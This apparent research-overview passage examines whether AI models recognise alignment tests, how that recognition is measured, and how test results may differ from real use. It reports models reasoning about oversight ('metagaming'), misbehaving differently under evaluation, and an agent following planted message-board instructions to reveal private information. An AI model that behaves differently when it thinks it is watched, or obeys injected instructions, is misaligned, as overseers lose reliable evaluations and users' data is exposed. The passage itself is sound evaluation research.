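Williams and colleagues measured recognition of tests in three ways, using replies written by GPT-5.2. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for remarks that someone was evaluating its alignment, and for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario.

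| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Handcrafted and benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | Within 2.6-fold of the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6-fold of the real rate | 0.84% to 76.0% |

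The detector often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of its false alarms came from conversations where users were informally testing the model or doing schoolwork.

The simulated conversations in this comparison came from GPT-5.2's own deployment, so the model was continuing text it had written. The comparison doesn't show whether a newer model would notice that an older one had written its side of the conversation.

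Models recognized the test more often in a later simulation of agentic work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and Sol received 73. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model had stated a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so stated suspicion does not explain the difference, though suspicion missing from the models' reasoning could.

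OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that an environment is simulated, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This may already be happening, since thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

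Evaluators can't correct for models recognizing a test by assuming that they behave better in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick.

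In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the rate substantially in opposite directions. The test and real situations matched only approximately, so part of the gap between their results may have other causes.

### Limits of the evidence

All these forecasts come from one developer, which also supplied the conversations, models and graders. For the GPT-5 series, the same GPT-5 grader produced both the forecasts and the rates measured after release. If it misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. Graders also read the models' reasoning to detect deception, so they could miss more deception if future models reveal less in their reasoning.

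The method cannot reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

The results for GPT-5.4 cover one step within a family of similar models, and for many misbehaviors its rate was close to GPT-5.2's. One step can't show how errors accumulate over several generations. Suppose that using prefixes one generation old causes a 1.5-fold error. If every further generation adds an error of the same size in the same direction, prefixes five generations old would cause a 7.6-fold error. If the directions are random, a typical error after five generations would be about 2.5-fold.

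Repeating the forecast at every release, as the small-steps argument suggests, would keep the prefixes recent but would not help if one step were unusually large. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case: a model trained to work for long periods failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use and paused access. Old conversations with a model that works only briefly would contain few of the situations where those failures arise.

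OpenAI could measure the effect of a prefix's age by having its newest model answer conversations from each of the previous four releases in the same environment. WildChat allows only a rough version of this test because its users and product also differed.

### Testing traffic between agents

People wrote most of the requests in these conversations, and people's requests change fairly slowly. When one AI agent writes to another, both sides can change with each model generation, so old prefixes may become outdated much faster.

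OpenAI has begun testing how agents respond to each other. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by revealing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the evaluators had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this misbehavior, and the messages did not come from a more capable agent. OpenAI also noticed agents working for the same user communicating with each other, but none of its published measurements cover this.

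A forecast for such traffic would need records of real exchanges between agents, including the files and tool results they relied on. As in any backtest, the reading model would have to stay the same. Suppose an old assistant misbehaves in 0.2% of exchanges with old agents and 0.5% of exchanges with new ones, while a new assistant misbehaves in 0.1% of exchanges with new agents. Comparing only the pairs in use at each time would show a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% and hide the fact that the new agents' messages made the old assistant misbehave two and a half times as often.

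The simulation would also have to continue for more than one reply. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a chat, but an agent pursuing a goal can try again after a refusal. Before release, evaluators would have to use a current agent to write those further attempts. Once the new agents are in use, evaluators could rerun the same tasks with them and the old assistant to measure how much the earlier tests had understated the problem.
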